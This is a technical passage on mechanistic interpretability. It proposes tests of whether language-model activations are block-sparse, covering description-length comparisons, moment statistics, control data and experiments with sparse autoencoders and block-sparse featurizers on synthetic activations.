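Choose one layer of one model. Collect about ten million activations for training, one million for choosing settings and one million for the final score. Split them by document, because neighbouring words share context and a split by word would leak training data into the test set. Subtract the mean. A few tokens, often the first in a text, can have activations so large that they dominate the variance, so report results with and without them. Then fit:

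1. PCA with $r$ components, or factor analysis, which also gives each of the $d$ numbers its own noise variance.
2. An SAE with $k$ active latents.
3. A block-sparse model with $k$ active blocks of size $b$.
4. A hybrid with $r$ coordinates that are always on and $k$ active blocks, trained together.
5. A mixture of local subspaces, which assigns each activation to one of $C$ regions. Region $c$ has its own centre $m_c$ and its own dense model, $x = m_c + U_c a + \varepsilon$.

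The mixture resembles a block model with one active block ($k = 1$). It belongs in the comparison because activations from code and from French prose might each be low-dimensional without being sums of reusable parts.

Fel and colleagues offer three designs for the block model. The simplest computes every block's code with one linear map and keeps the $k$ longest codes. The second ties the encoder to the decoder and makes the directions inside each block orthonormal. The third shortens every code by a threshold amount and sets codes shorter than the threshold to zero.

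The SAE and the block model should differ only in the grouping. Block codes can be negative, unlike standard SAE values, which could favour the block model. Training the SAE as a block model with $b = 1$ removes this difference. A fair test would then repeat the fit for $b = 2, 3, 4, 6$ and $8$, keeping the total number of directions $Gb$ constant. It would also score each dictionary with matching pursuit, in case the single-pass encoder picks the wrong units.

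### Counting bits at equal accuracy

Fix the accuracy first, for example at 10 per cent of the variance unexplained, and give each model the settings that reach it with the fewest bits on the validation data. The cost per activation is

$$L = L_{\text{select}} + L_{\text{values}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{N}.$$

Here $L_{\text{select}}$ is the code length needed to identify the active units, $L_{\text{values}}$ is the length needed to encode their coordinates, rounded to a fixed step, and $L_{\text{residual}}$ is the length needed to correct the reconstruction until it reaches the target. The last term spreads the dictionary's code length over $N$ activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) compare SAEs in a similar way in *Interpretability as Compression*, where accuracy can mean either reconstruction error or the change in the network's own loss. Both are worth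 reporting because the network may not use some of the variance.

The dense model uses no bits for selection, and the mixture uses at most $\log_2 C$ bits to select one of its $C$ components. With 20 of 4,096 blocks active, the block model needs about 179 bits to identify them. An SAE with the same 24,576 directions needs 1,089 bits if it has to use 120 of them, one for each coordinate of the active blocks. But if one direction per concept is enough, the SAE needs only 231 bits and encodes 20 values instead of 120. Blocks therefore give a shorter total description than the SAE only if concepts use several of their dimensions at once.

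The residual needs some care. Let $\lambda_i$ be its variance along its $i$-th principal axis. Under a Gaussian code, the correction costs

$$L_{\text{residual}} = \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the largest error left on any axis, chosen so that the total remaining error meets the target. If a sparse model uses a separate $\lambda_i$ for each axis, its residual code is a dense model and the whole has become a hybrid. For the purely sparse models, use a single variance for all directions.

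The receiver needs only the decoder. At 16 bits per number, a decoder with 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions takes 302 million bits. Spread over $N$ activations, that adds 30 bits per activation if $N$ is ten million and 302 if $N$ is one million. PCA with 300 components adds less than half a bit per activation at the larger $N$. Which method needs fewer bits in total can change with $N$, so any result should state $N$.

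The block model's training objective already contains a version of this accounting. Fel and colleagues assume a fixed dictionary, noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and blocks that are active with probability $\pi$, with codes spread evenly over a ball of volume $V$ when active. The most probable code then minimises half the squared error plus a fixed price for each active block,

$$\lambda = \sigma^2\left(\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \log V\right).$$

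The first logarithm is the description length needed to specify that the block is on, and the second is the length needed to specify where in the ball its code lies. Rare blocks and blocks with many dimensions therefore have to remove more error to be worth using.

### A moment test for blocks

Description length compares whole models. A simpler statistic looks for coordinates that switch on together even though they are uncorrelated.

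Suppose that a block is active with probability $\pi$ and that, when it is active, its coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Write $z_1 = s g_1$ and $z_2 = s g_2$, where $s$ is 1 when the block is active and 0 otherwise. Then

$$E[z_1z_2] = 0, \qquad E[z_1^2] = \pi, \qquad E[z_1^4] = 3\pi, \qquad E[z_1^2z_2^2] = \pi.$$

The linear correlation is zero, so PCA sees nothing. The kurtosis, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is $3\pi/\pi^2 = 3/\pi$. The *co-activation ratio*

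$$R = \frac{E[z_1^2z_2^2]}{E[z_1^2]\,E[z_2^2]}$$

is $1/\pi$, because a large value of one coordinate shows that the block is on and the other coordinate is probably large too. For $\pi = 0.05$:

| Source of the data | Kurtosis | $R$ within a group | $R$ between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense Gaussian with a varying overall length | $3c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Independent sparse directions | 60 | 1 | 1 |
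| Independent blocks | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| Mixture with 20 equally likely subspaces | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The last column is needed to tell some of these cases apart. If the whole activation varies in length between tokens, all its coordinates grow and shrink together, which raises $R$ to the same value $c > 1$ for every pair, even in a dense model. In a mixture (ignoring the centres and any overlap between subspaces), two subspaces are never active together, so $R$ between them is zero.

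The wrong axes can make two independent sparse directions look like a block. Rotating such a pair by 45 degrees gives coordinates with a kurtosis of 31.5 and a ratio $R$ of 29.5, higher than the block's 20. Computing $R$ for every rotation of the pair within its plane and keeping the smallest value prevents this error. The minimum is 1 for independent directions and 20 for the Gaussian block, whose distribution does not change under rotation.

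The codes don't have to be Gaussian. For example, a code that places seven equally likely weekdays on a circle, with a weekday present in 5 per cent of activations, has a kurtosis of 30 and a ratio of 10.

### How superposition hides the signal

These figures assume direct access to the codes, but a researcher can measure only $x$. Projecting $x$ onto one direction of a block gives $y = z_1 + n$, where $n$ is interference from the other active blocks. About $kb$ coordinates are active, and each contributes $1/d$ to the variance on average, so the variance of $n$ is about $kb/d$.

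Take $k = 20$, $b = 6$, $d = 768$ and $G = 4{,}096$. Each block is active with probability $\pi = k/G = 0.0049$, so without interference the kurtosis is 614 and the ratio is 205. The interference has variance 0.156, and the block's share of the variance of $y$ is

$$\frac{k/G}{k/G + kb/d} = \frac{1}{1 + Gb/d} = \frac{1}{33}.$$

Independent Gaussian noise multiplies the kurtosis's excess over 3 and the ratio's excess over 1 by the square of this share. The kurtosis falls from 614.4 to $3 + 611.4/1{,}089 = 3.56$, and the ratio falls from 204.8 to 1.19. Both are close to the values for dense Gaussian data, even though every activation is exactly block-sparse.

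The share depends on the number of dictionary directions per dimension but not on $k$, which cancels out. The same blocks in a model with 4,096 dimensions would give a kurtosis of 15.5, so wider models make the test easier.

A kurtosis of 3.56 is still detectable if the direction is known in advance, since the standard error with 100,000 independent activations is about 0.1. But searching for the direction can turn up high kurtosis in pure noise. In a sample of 100,000 Gaussian noise vectors in 768 dimensions, a direction pointing at any one vector gives that vector a projection of about 28 standard deviations, which alone raises the sample kurtosis to about 8.8. The direction must therefore be found on the training data and tested on new data.

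Subtracting the estimated contributions of the other blocks before projecting would reduce their interference. If this removed 90 per cent of the interference variance, the kurtosis would recover to about 38. But the subtraction relies on a fitted model, so the control data has to go through the same procedure. The codes of a block-sparse autoencoder cannot replace the raw projections, because the encoder switches whole blocks on and off and so produces a high ratio from any input.

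### Gaussian, regrouped and planted data

The basic control is Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The test trains all five models on this data from scratch. The dense model should win, because no code for Gaussian data can improve on an ideal dense one. Simple rounding wastes about a quarter of a bit per value, so if a sparse model wins by more than that, there is a mistake in the bit accounting. If the real activations have sparse structure, a sparse model should beat the dense one on them, even though it loses on the Gaussian data.

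A further control accounts for variation in the activations' lengths. To build it, one rescales the real activations so that their covariance is the identity, replaces each activation's direction with a random one while keeping its length, and then undoes the rescaling. The resulting vectors have the same covariance and the same distribution of rescaled lengths as the real activations, but no blocks.

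One way to test the grouping itself is to shuffle the learned directions into new groups of $b$, exchanging only directions with similar activation frequencies, then retrain the encoder and score the model again. If concepts occupy blocks, the shuffled model should need many more bits, because the six directions of one active block are now spread across up to six groups. If it needs about the same number of bits, the learned groups are no more useful than the shuffled ones.

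A fair test also needs planted data, which are activations generated from a known block model, to check whether the protocol can detect blocks at all. These should have the same $d$, $k$, $b$ and $G$ as the fitted block model and the same amount of noise. They should be generated once with random blocks and once with the learned blocks, which overlap more realistically. The protocol's power is the share of planted data sets in which the block model wins. This check is necessary for GPT-2 because the coherence guarantee covers far fewer than 20 active blocks. If the power is 30 per cent, failing to find blocks in the real activations is only weak evidence against them. Repeating the test with data generated from each of the other four fitted models shows which models the protocol fails to distinguish.

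### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds equally good features in a random network and a trained one, its results don't show that the features come from learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on five versions of each model: the trained one, the original initialisation, two versions with redrawn weights (with and without the trained word embeddings), and the trained network with each word's embedding replaced by fresh Gaussian noise.

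A language model described what activates each of 100 latents from each SAE, and each description was scored on how well it identified the activating words. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise-input version stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smaller models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two.

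A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* suggested that the scores are similar because SAEs on random networks still learn latents that respond to one particular word, and those are the easiest to describe. The thread also quotes an earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, in which researchers found many single-word latents and others they could not interpret. Heap and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The similar scores therefore reflect a weakness in the scoring method more than a similarity between the networks.

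For block sparsity, this control has a different meaning, because an untrained network's activations may really be sparse if language itself is sparse. If the input is a sparse sum $\sum_j z_j d_j$, a random matrix $W$ turns it into $\sum_j z_j W d_j$, which has new directions but the same sparse codes. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make data look sparser. In their toy experiment, SAEs compressed sparse inputs much better than Gaussian ones, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer network. Their Gaussian data matched the mean and standard deviation of the original data, but not the full covariance.

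If the block model outperforms the dense model by the same margin on trained and untrained networks, the activations may well be block-sparse, but the structure comes from the input or the architecture. Only a larger advantage on the trained network is evidence that training produced the blocks.

Other methods separate trained and random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's raw dimensions without an SAE. With random weights, its detection score (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.80 to 0.61 on Qwen 3.5-4B, from 0.76 to 0.60 on Gemma 3-4B and from 0.84 to 0.68 on Mistral 7B. *The Signs Were Always There* attributes the remaining above-chance score to similarities between word embeddings that survive random projection. The control used one random seed.

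### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but held parts of the SAE at or near random starting values. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training. The *frozen encoder* computes the latents with fixed random weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

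The table gives their results, averaged over three seeds, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
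| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

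That conclusion holds, but their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds, a nonsignificant gap is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting point $w_0$ can be written as $0.8w_0 + 0.6v$, where training chooses $v$ freely among the unit vectors orthogonal to $w_0$. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly orthogonal to $w_0$, so the soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 still allows about 0.3, and the editing score at that setting was 0.681, compared with 0.562 for completely fixed directions drawn uniformly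 from the sphere. A small learned component thus seems to account for much of the baseline's performance. The frozen-decoder baseline still has a trained encoder, and probing uses that encoder's output.

A frozen decoder with random directions explained 43 per cent of the variance when the directions were drawn uniformly from the sphere, and 57 per cent when they were drawn from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance. A block model should therefore be compared with a baseline that has a trained encoder and frozen random blocks drawn using the activations' covariance.

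### Agreement between seeds

Repeated training runs show which units depend on the random starting point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, though automatic descriptions of latents could still score highly. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a difference between trained and random networks that description scores can miss.

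The unstable latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Block sparsity predicts something like this, since it determines each block's subspace but not the individual directions inside it. But together the unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of $d$, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A shared subspace that large is not evidence for blocks of two or six dimensions.

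A block test should therefore match individual blocks between runs. For two blocks with orthonormal directions, the average squared cosine $\lVert D_gD_h^\top\rVert_F^2/b$ (the sum of the squared entries of $D_gD_h^\top$, divided by $b$) measures how closely they match. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $b/d$ for random ones, which is 0.008 for six-dimensional blocks in GPT-2. Here too, the test should compare competing models at equal accuracy. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, a ReLU SAE with 62 active latents had only 0.3 per cent unstable latents, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the SAE with 64 active latents.

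Judging small differences in score also requires several seeds. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four SAE variants with three seeds each to separate real differences from training noise. He advises against two of the metrics in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, and found the others noisier than researchers assume.

### False discoveries among concept labels

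A researcher who compares thousands of units with a concept label will find some that fit by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this problem with *knockoffs*. Each latent gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A classifier is then trained on the originals and copies together. Each latent's score $W$ is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's. If a latent is associated with the label only by chance, its copy should be as likely as the original to have the larger coefficient, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates the number of false discoveries among the strongly positive ones.

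Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method selected the 129 latents with $W \ge 0.158$, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries on average. Under the selection rule, at most 11 latents could have scored $-0.158$ or lower.

Enkhbayar infers that the remaining 75 per cent of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not support this, because a latent could represent French or punctuation without predicting sentiment. The guarantee also assumes that the copies reproduce the distribution of the latents. He drew the copies from a Gaussian with matching covariance, so they are almost never exactly zero, whereas a sparse latent is exactly zero on many inputs. The result comes from one seed and concerns association with one label, so it is no evidence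 for or against block sparsity.

Knockoffs could still help with the concept-prediction part of the comparison. A version for blocks would copy whole blocks, reproduce their zeros, and test each block as a unit.

### Which result favours which description

Parts of this protocol have been used before. Fel and colleagues compared block models with SAEs by description length and tested them on planted data together with a mixture of local subspaces. The controls with untrained networks, frozen random directions and repeated seeds already exist for ordinary SAEs.

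The remaining steps are proposals that none of the studies discussed so far has carried out: comparing all five models on the same real activations, running the moment test with its search over rotations, creating Gaussian and length-matched surrogates for real activations, randomly regrouping learned directions, testing on planted data matched to a fitted model, and using knockoffs for whole blocks.

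| Result on held-out data | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The dense model needs the fewest bits, and the protocol reliably detects planted blocks | Dense low-dimensional model |
| $R$ is equally high within and between groups | Dense model with varying length |
| $b = 1$ needs the fewest bits, kurtosis is high, and some rotation brings $R$ close to 1 | Direction-sparse model |
| $b > 1$ needs the fewest bits, regrouping removes the gain, and $R$ is high within blocks but near 1 between them | Block-sparse model |
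| Adding always-on coordinates to the blocks saves more bits than it costs, and removing the blocks loses bits | Hybrid |
| One subspace per activation is enough, and $R$ between subspaces is near 0 | Mixture of local subspaces |
| The block model wins by the same margin on untrained networks | Blocks inherited from the input or architecture |
| A sparse model also wins on the Gaussian surrogate | None, because the bit count contains an error |
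| No model wins clearly, and the protocol also misses planted blocks | None, because the test has too little power |

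## Experiments on synthetic activations with known structure

With artificial data, a researcher can compare every learned block with the true one. Fel and colleagues ran such a test before training their block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) on a real vision model, and other groups have since run similar tests.

### A sum of segments, circles and surfaces

The toy data have 128 true factors in 128 dimensions. Half of the factors are line segments. The rest are circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), which span two or three dimensions. Fel and colleagues centred every factor, scaled them all to the same average size and gave each a random orientation. An activation is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen factors, without noise. The training set has 300,000 activations and the test set has 100,000.

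They match each true factor to the learned block whose activity best predicts when the factor is present. On the test activations that contain the factor, they then compare its true contribution $m$ with the contribution $\hat m$ of the matched block alone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert m - \hat m\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert m - \bar m\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average true contribution. An SAE has no blocks, so for each factor they use as many latents as the factor has dimensions, choosing the ones that fit best. For an upper limit, they use an oracle that knows which subspaces are active and fits the activation to them by least squares.

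| Model | Mean $R^2$ | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Three BSF designs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| SAE (TopK) | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The BSFs score about as far below the oracle as the true blocks would if read in a single pass. Even a projection onto a factor's true $b$-dimensional subspace picks up interference from the other three factors, so its expected score is $1 - 3b/128$, which averages about 0.96 over the 128 factors.

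The SAE's low score measures how well its latents match the factors, not how well it reconstructs the whole activation. Fel and colleagues describe their SAE as a BSF with $b = 1$, so its codes can be negative, and a dictionary with one latent per axis of each factor would have scored close to the BSFs. The average of 0.53 does not show which factors the SAE failed to recover, because perfect recovery of the segments and almost no recovery of the curved factors would give the same value.

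Recovery works here even though the coherence guarantee does not apply. With four active blocks, the guarantee requires every cosine between blocks to be below $1/7$, or about 0.14, and a typical pair of random three-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions exceeds that. This supports the view that the guarantee is pessimistic. But the toy problem is also easy, because its factors have about 240 directions in total, fewer than two per dimension, whereas SASA's dictionary for GPT-2 has 32 per dimension.

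### Signed codes and sums

SMixAE, an autoencoder by Francel, also uses small subspaces as its units. It passes the input through a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, and then selects the strongest subspaces across a batch of activations. Fel and colleagues removed the LeakyReLU and selected a fixed number of subspaces for each activation, which raised $R^2$ from 0.71 to 0.85.

Negative codes matter because a centred circle has points in all four quadrants of its plane. A full ReLU would turn the weekday point $(-0.22,\ 0.97)$ into $(0,\ 0.97)$ and would lose half the variance over the whole circle. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect because it made both changes at once. Every toy activation contains exactly four factors, so a fixed count per activation may suit these data better than real activations.

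The mixture of factor analysers, from Shafran and colleagues, assigns each activation to one subspace, so it cannot represent a sum of four factors. Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces but selected several for each activation and fitted their codes jointly by least squares, with an optional short round of further training. This raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88. The mixture had therefore found useful subspaces, and most of its failure came from using only one per activation. Fel and colleagues regard this fix as a heuristic because it abandons the mixture's assumption about how the data are generated.

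### Blocks split too

Results for BSFs were less favourable in an independent test. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built a similar data set, the *Manifold Zoo*, with 64 segments and 64 curved features in 128 dimensions and four features active at a time. In a second version, some features tend to occur together. They trained the BSF design with orthonormal blocks and a tied encoder, using 256 blocks of size three and $k = 4$. They compared it with an SAE that has the same number of parameters and 12 active latents, and with two methods that group the SAE's latents after training according to how they activate.

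| Method | Mean $R^2$, independent features | Mean $R^2$, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, individual latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The comparison of 0.77 with 0.36 exaggerates the advantage of blocks. Even if the SAE learned a perfect pair of latents for every axis of every feature, one for positive and one for negative values, a single latent would explain only half the variance of a segment, a quarter of a circle's and a sixth of a sphere's. The average over the Zoo is about 0.35, so if the score comes from one nonnegative latent per feature, 0.36 doesn't indicate a bad dictionary. The grouped scores are a fairer comparison. The BSF leads by 0.12 on independent features and by 0.18 on correlated features, because grouping methods can make errors when features occur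 together.

The BSF's 0.77 is also well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report for nearly the same task. They report each model's best result from a sweep over $k$, $G$ and $b$. If they chose the settings by $R^2$, nobody could choose them the same way on real activations, where the true factors are unknown.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs that differed only in the random seed. Almost every segment, sphere, helix and torus could be recovered from a single block in almost every run. Results for the other shapes varied from seed to seed. They sometimes needed two blocks to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8 and sometimes didn't reach it with eight. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run. The correlated data gave similar results.

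When a feature splits, its two blocks usually cover nearly orthogonal parts of its subspace, whereas an SAE's latents cover different stretches of a curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the feature at around the third epoch, and their overlap rose to about twice the level for random pairs. They then moved apart until they were almost orthogonal. Jerpelea and Ananthram propose that each block learns only from the activations that switch it on, which reinforces its initial differences from the other block. Once each block accounts for something that the other does not, the training objective does not favour removing either. They say they do not fully understand the effect, partly because the two blocks would reconstruct the feature best if they were active together, and with $k = 4$ there is usually no room for both.

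Features still split whether the dictionary has 128, 256 or 512 blocks, even though there are exactly 128 features. Raising $k$ makes splitting worse, and at $k = 8$ no feature fits into a single block. With four active features and eight slots, a BSF can use two blocks per feature without losing anything. This is a problem for real activations, where the number of active features is unknown and probably changes with the input.

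Splitting also affects the comparison of blocks between training runs. Low agreement between seeds could mean that the blocks do not exist or that the runs split real blocks differently. Planted data can show how much disagreement to expect from splitting alone.

### Tournament Top-K and mixed block sizes

To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram propose *Tournament Top-K*, a different rule for selecting blocks in a BSF. For each activation, the rule goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest. It skips any block whose subspace overlaps with that of an already accepted block by more than 0.1 (on a scale that counts only the directions the blocks use) and records a win for the accepted block. It stops after $k$ blocks.

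Two blocks that share a feature therefore cannot both be active. The block the rule selects has to reconstruct the feature alone, so both blocks learn the whole feature and their overlap increases. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever both are candidates. The rule starts only after about 16 epochs because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features.

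On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (The BSF's mean $R^2$ in the table above is also 0.77, but that is a different measure.) Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the thresholds by watching how overlaps develop on this kind of data, where features have random orientations. In a real network, two related concepts may have overlapping subspaces and still occur together, and the rule could then suppress one of them.

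They could not get a BSF to learn which features need large blocks. They gave it 128 blocks of size one, 38 of size two and 90 of size three, apparently two blocks for each true feature of that size. With ordinary selection, the larger blocks had longer codes and were selected too often, so most segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks. Dividing each code's length by $\sqrt{b}$ favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. Subtracting a penalty proportional to $b$ also failed, as did replacing top-$k$ selection with learned thresholds and a penalty on the number of active blocks.

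A correct assignment would have had a lower loss than a BSF with equal blocks, so the problem is the training process, not the objective. Features settle into blocks in the first few epochs, and moving one later would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. A trained model's block sizes are therefore weak evidence about the features' true dimensions.

### When an SAE tiles a feature

An SAE can *capture* a multidimensional feature with a few latents that span its subspace, or *tile* it with many latents that each cover a small region, like the weekday latents around the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) analyses both possibilities. A manifold here is a curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, the paper gives conditions under which an idealised sparse decoder with a suitable fixed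 dictionary can capture a manifold compactly. Jerpelea and Ananthram cite it as finding that SAEs tile manifolds in practice.

Fel and colleagues attribute tiling to the limit on how many latents may be active at once. Capturing a $b$-dimensional feature uses up to $b$ active latents at a time, while tiling it can use just one, with some error. As the limit gets lower, the best solution shifts from capturing features to tiling them.

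Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of the budget directly. They generated 768-dimensional activations, each the sum of four features plus 1 per cent noise. The features came from a set of 256, each with 1 to 16 dimensions and all with equal average strength. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and their block model, SASA, with the same number of directions. SASA always had four active blocks, of size 16 for 64 active coordinates and size 8 for 32. For each feature, they counted the latents that supply 90 per cent of the SAE's output in the feature's subspace, measured by summed squared length. They averaged the results over three seeds.

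| Feature dimension | SAE latents per feature, 64 active | SAE latents per feature, 32 active | Variance explained by SAE, 64 / 32 active | Variance explained by SASA, 64 / 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% / 99.6% | 97.8% / 91.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% / 98.5% | 98.9% / 96.0% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% / 96.7% | 98.4% / 97.6% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% / 94.3% | 97.8% / 84.1% |
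| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% / 47.1% | 95.6% / 83.0% |

With 64 active latents, the SAE uses about two latents per dimension, as expected from capture with nonnegative values, which needs one latent for each end of each axis. This limit is large enough because four features have at most 64 dimensions between them. If feature dimensions are spread evenly over the range, four features have about 33 dimensions on average, slightly more than the smaller limit on active latents allows. The 16-dimensional features degrade first because their strength is spread over the most directions, so capturing each direction helps the least.

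The variance explained falls by half as the count rises from 31.8 to 646.8 latents per feature, so the increase can't be explained by a more accurate reconstruction. Many of the counted latents must contribute to several features, because the dictionary has only 4,096 latents. Even if only 16 of the 256 features had 16 dimensions, giving each its own 647 latents would take more than 10,000. The SAE stops representing these features well when the budget is too small, but the latent count overstates how finely it tiles them.

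At the smaller budget, SASA explains much more of the 16-dimensional features than the SAE does, but less of the one-, four- and twelve-dimensional ones. Its blocks of size 8 are too small to hold a 12-dimensional feature, which also has to share the four available slots with the other active features.

Letting an SAE activate enough latents does not guarantee that it will capture a whole shape. In a smaller demonstration, Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5 per cent noise. Their TopK and BatchTopK SAEs could activate four latents, more than the dimension of any of these shapes, but still assigned latents to local regions of the shapes, while one SASA block responded across each whole shape.

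For SAEs that penalise the sum of latent values, they also prove that adding directions can lower the loss. For example, if a two-dimensional feature has strength $t$ at 45 degrees to both axes, two latents along the axes represent it with values of $t/\sqrt2$ each, which add up to about $1.41t$. A latent along the diagonal represents the same point with the single value $t$, so adding it lowers the penalty even though the original pair was already sufficient. The theorem covers any new direction within the subspace, if the penalty is small enough and the feature is spread evenly over a sphere. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest values, so it doesn't explain the tiling by those models.

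### Subspaces that a network forms itself

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained small networks and looked at how the networks arranged their features, rather than planting the subspaces by hand as in the experiments above. One network compresses 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each group has no active feature a quarter of the time and exactly one the rest of the time.

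After training, the two groups occupied orthogonal subspaces. Features in the same group, which never occur together, overlapped. When Huang and Hahn made each group inactive 75 per cent of the time, the subspaces were no longer fully orthogonal, as expected under superposition when blocks are rarely active.

They also varied the number of dimensions available to four groups of features, two with 5 features and two with 15. The unexplained variance was 1.6 per cent with 16 dimensions and 6.6 per cent with 12. With 10, four orthogonal subspaces did not fit, so the two large groups shared space and the unexplained variance rose to 16.6 per cent. Each feature in a large group is active only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in a small group, so interference between the large groups adds less error. A method that looks for separate blocks may therefore fail in a network with too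 few dimensions, because the blocks have merged.

Huang and Hahn developed *neighbor distance minimization* (NDM) to find such subspaces without knowing the features. It rotates the activation space, divides the coordinates into groups, and adjusts the rotation so that each activation has a close neighbour within every group. It then merges groups that share a lot of information. NDM recovered the true groups exactly or almost exactly on the toy networks, with more errors in the larger networks.

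NDM divides the whole space into orthogonal parts, all of which are in use for every activation, so it does not test block sparsity. Single directions also describe the toy data exactly, since an SAE with 40 latents, at most two of them active, would reproduce every state. The groups add information about which directions are never active together.

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to GPT-2 Small. They replaced the part of an activation in one subspace with the corresponding part from another input and measured how much the output changed. They then scored how concentrated the effects were, from 0 if all subspaces have equal effects to nearly 1 if a single subspace has nearly all the effect. NDM averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones. However, they chose NDM's settings by the score on these same tests, which favours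 NDM, and other settings scored as low as 0.52. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, some subspaces affected the use of facts stored in the model but not facts given in the prompt, and others did the reverse. The subspaces have at least 32 dimensions, far more than the blocks of a BSF.

### False blocks and dense data

These experiments measure how well a method recovers subspaces that exist in the data. None includes dense low-dimensional data, so none shows how often a block model would find blocks where there are none. Huang and Hahn come closest by using groups that are always active, but their data are still sparse within each group.

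The planted one-dimensional features provide a partial control, because a correct method should not report them as multidimensional. Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that represented up to three unrelated segments. They also trained a block *crosscoder*, which describes the activations of two models with one shared code, and its blocks often combined a feature found only in one model with an unrelated feature found only in the other. Reserving some blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer.

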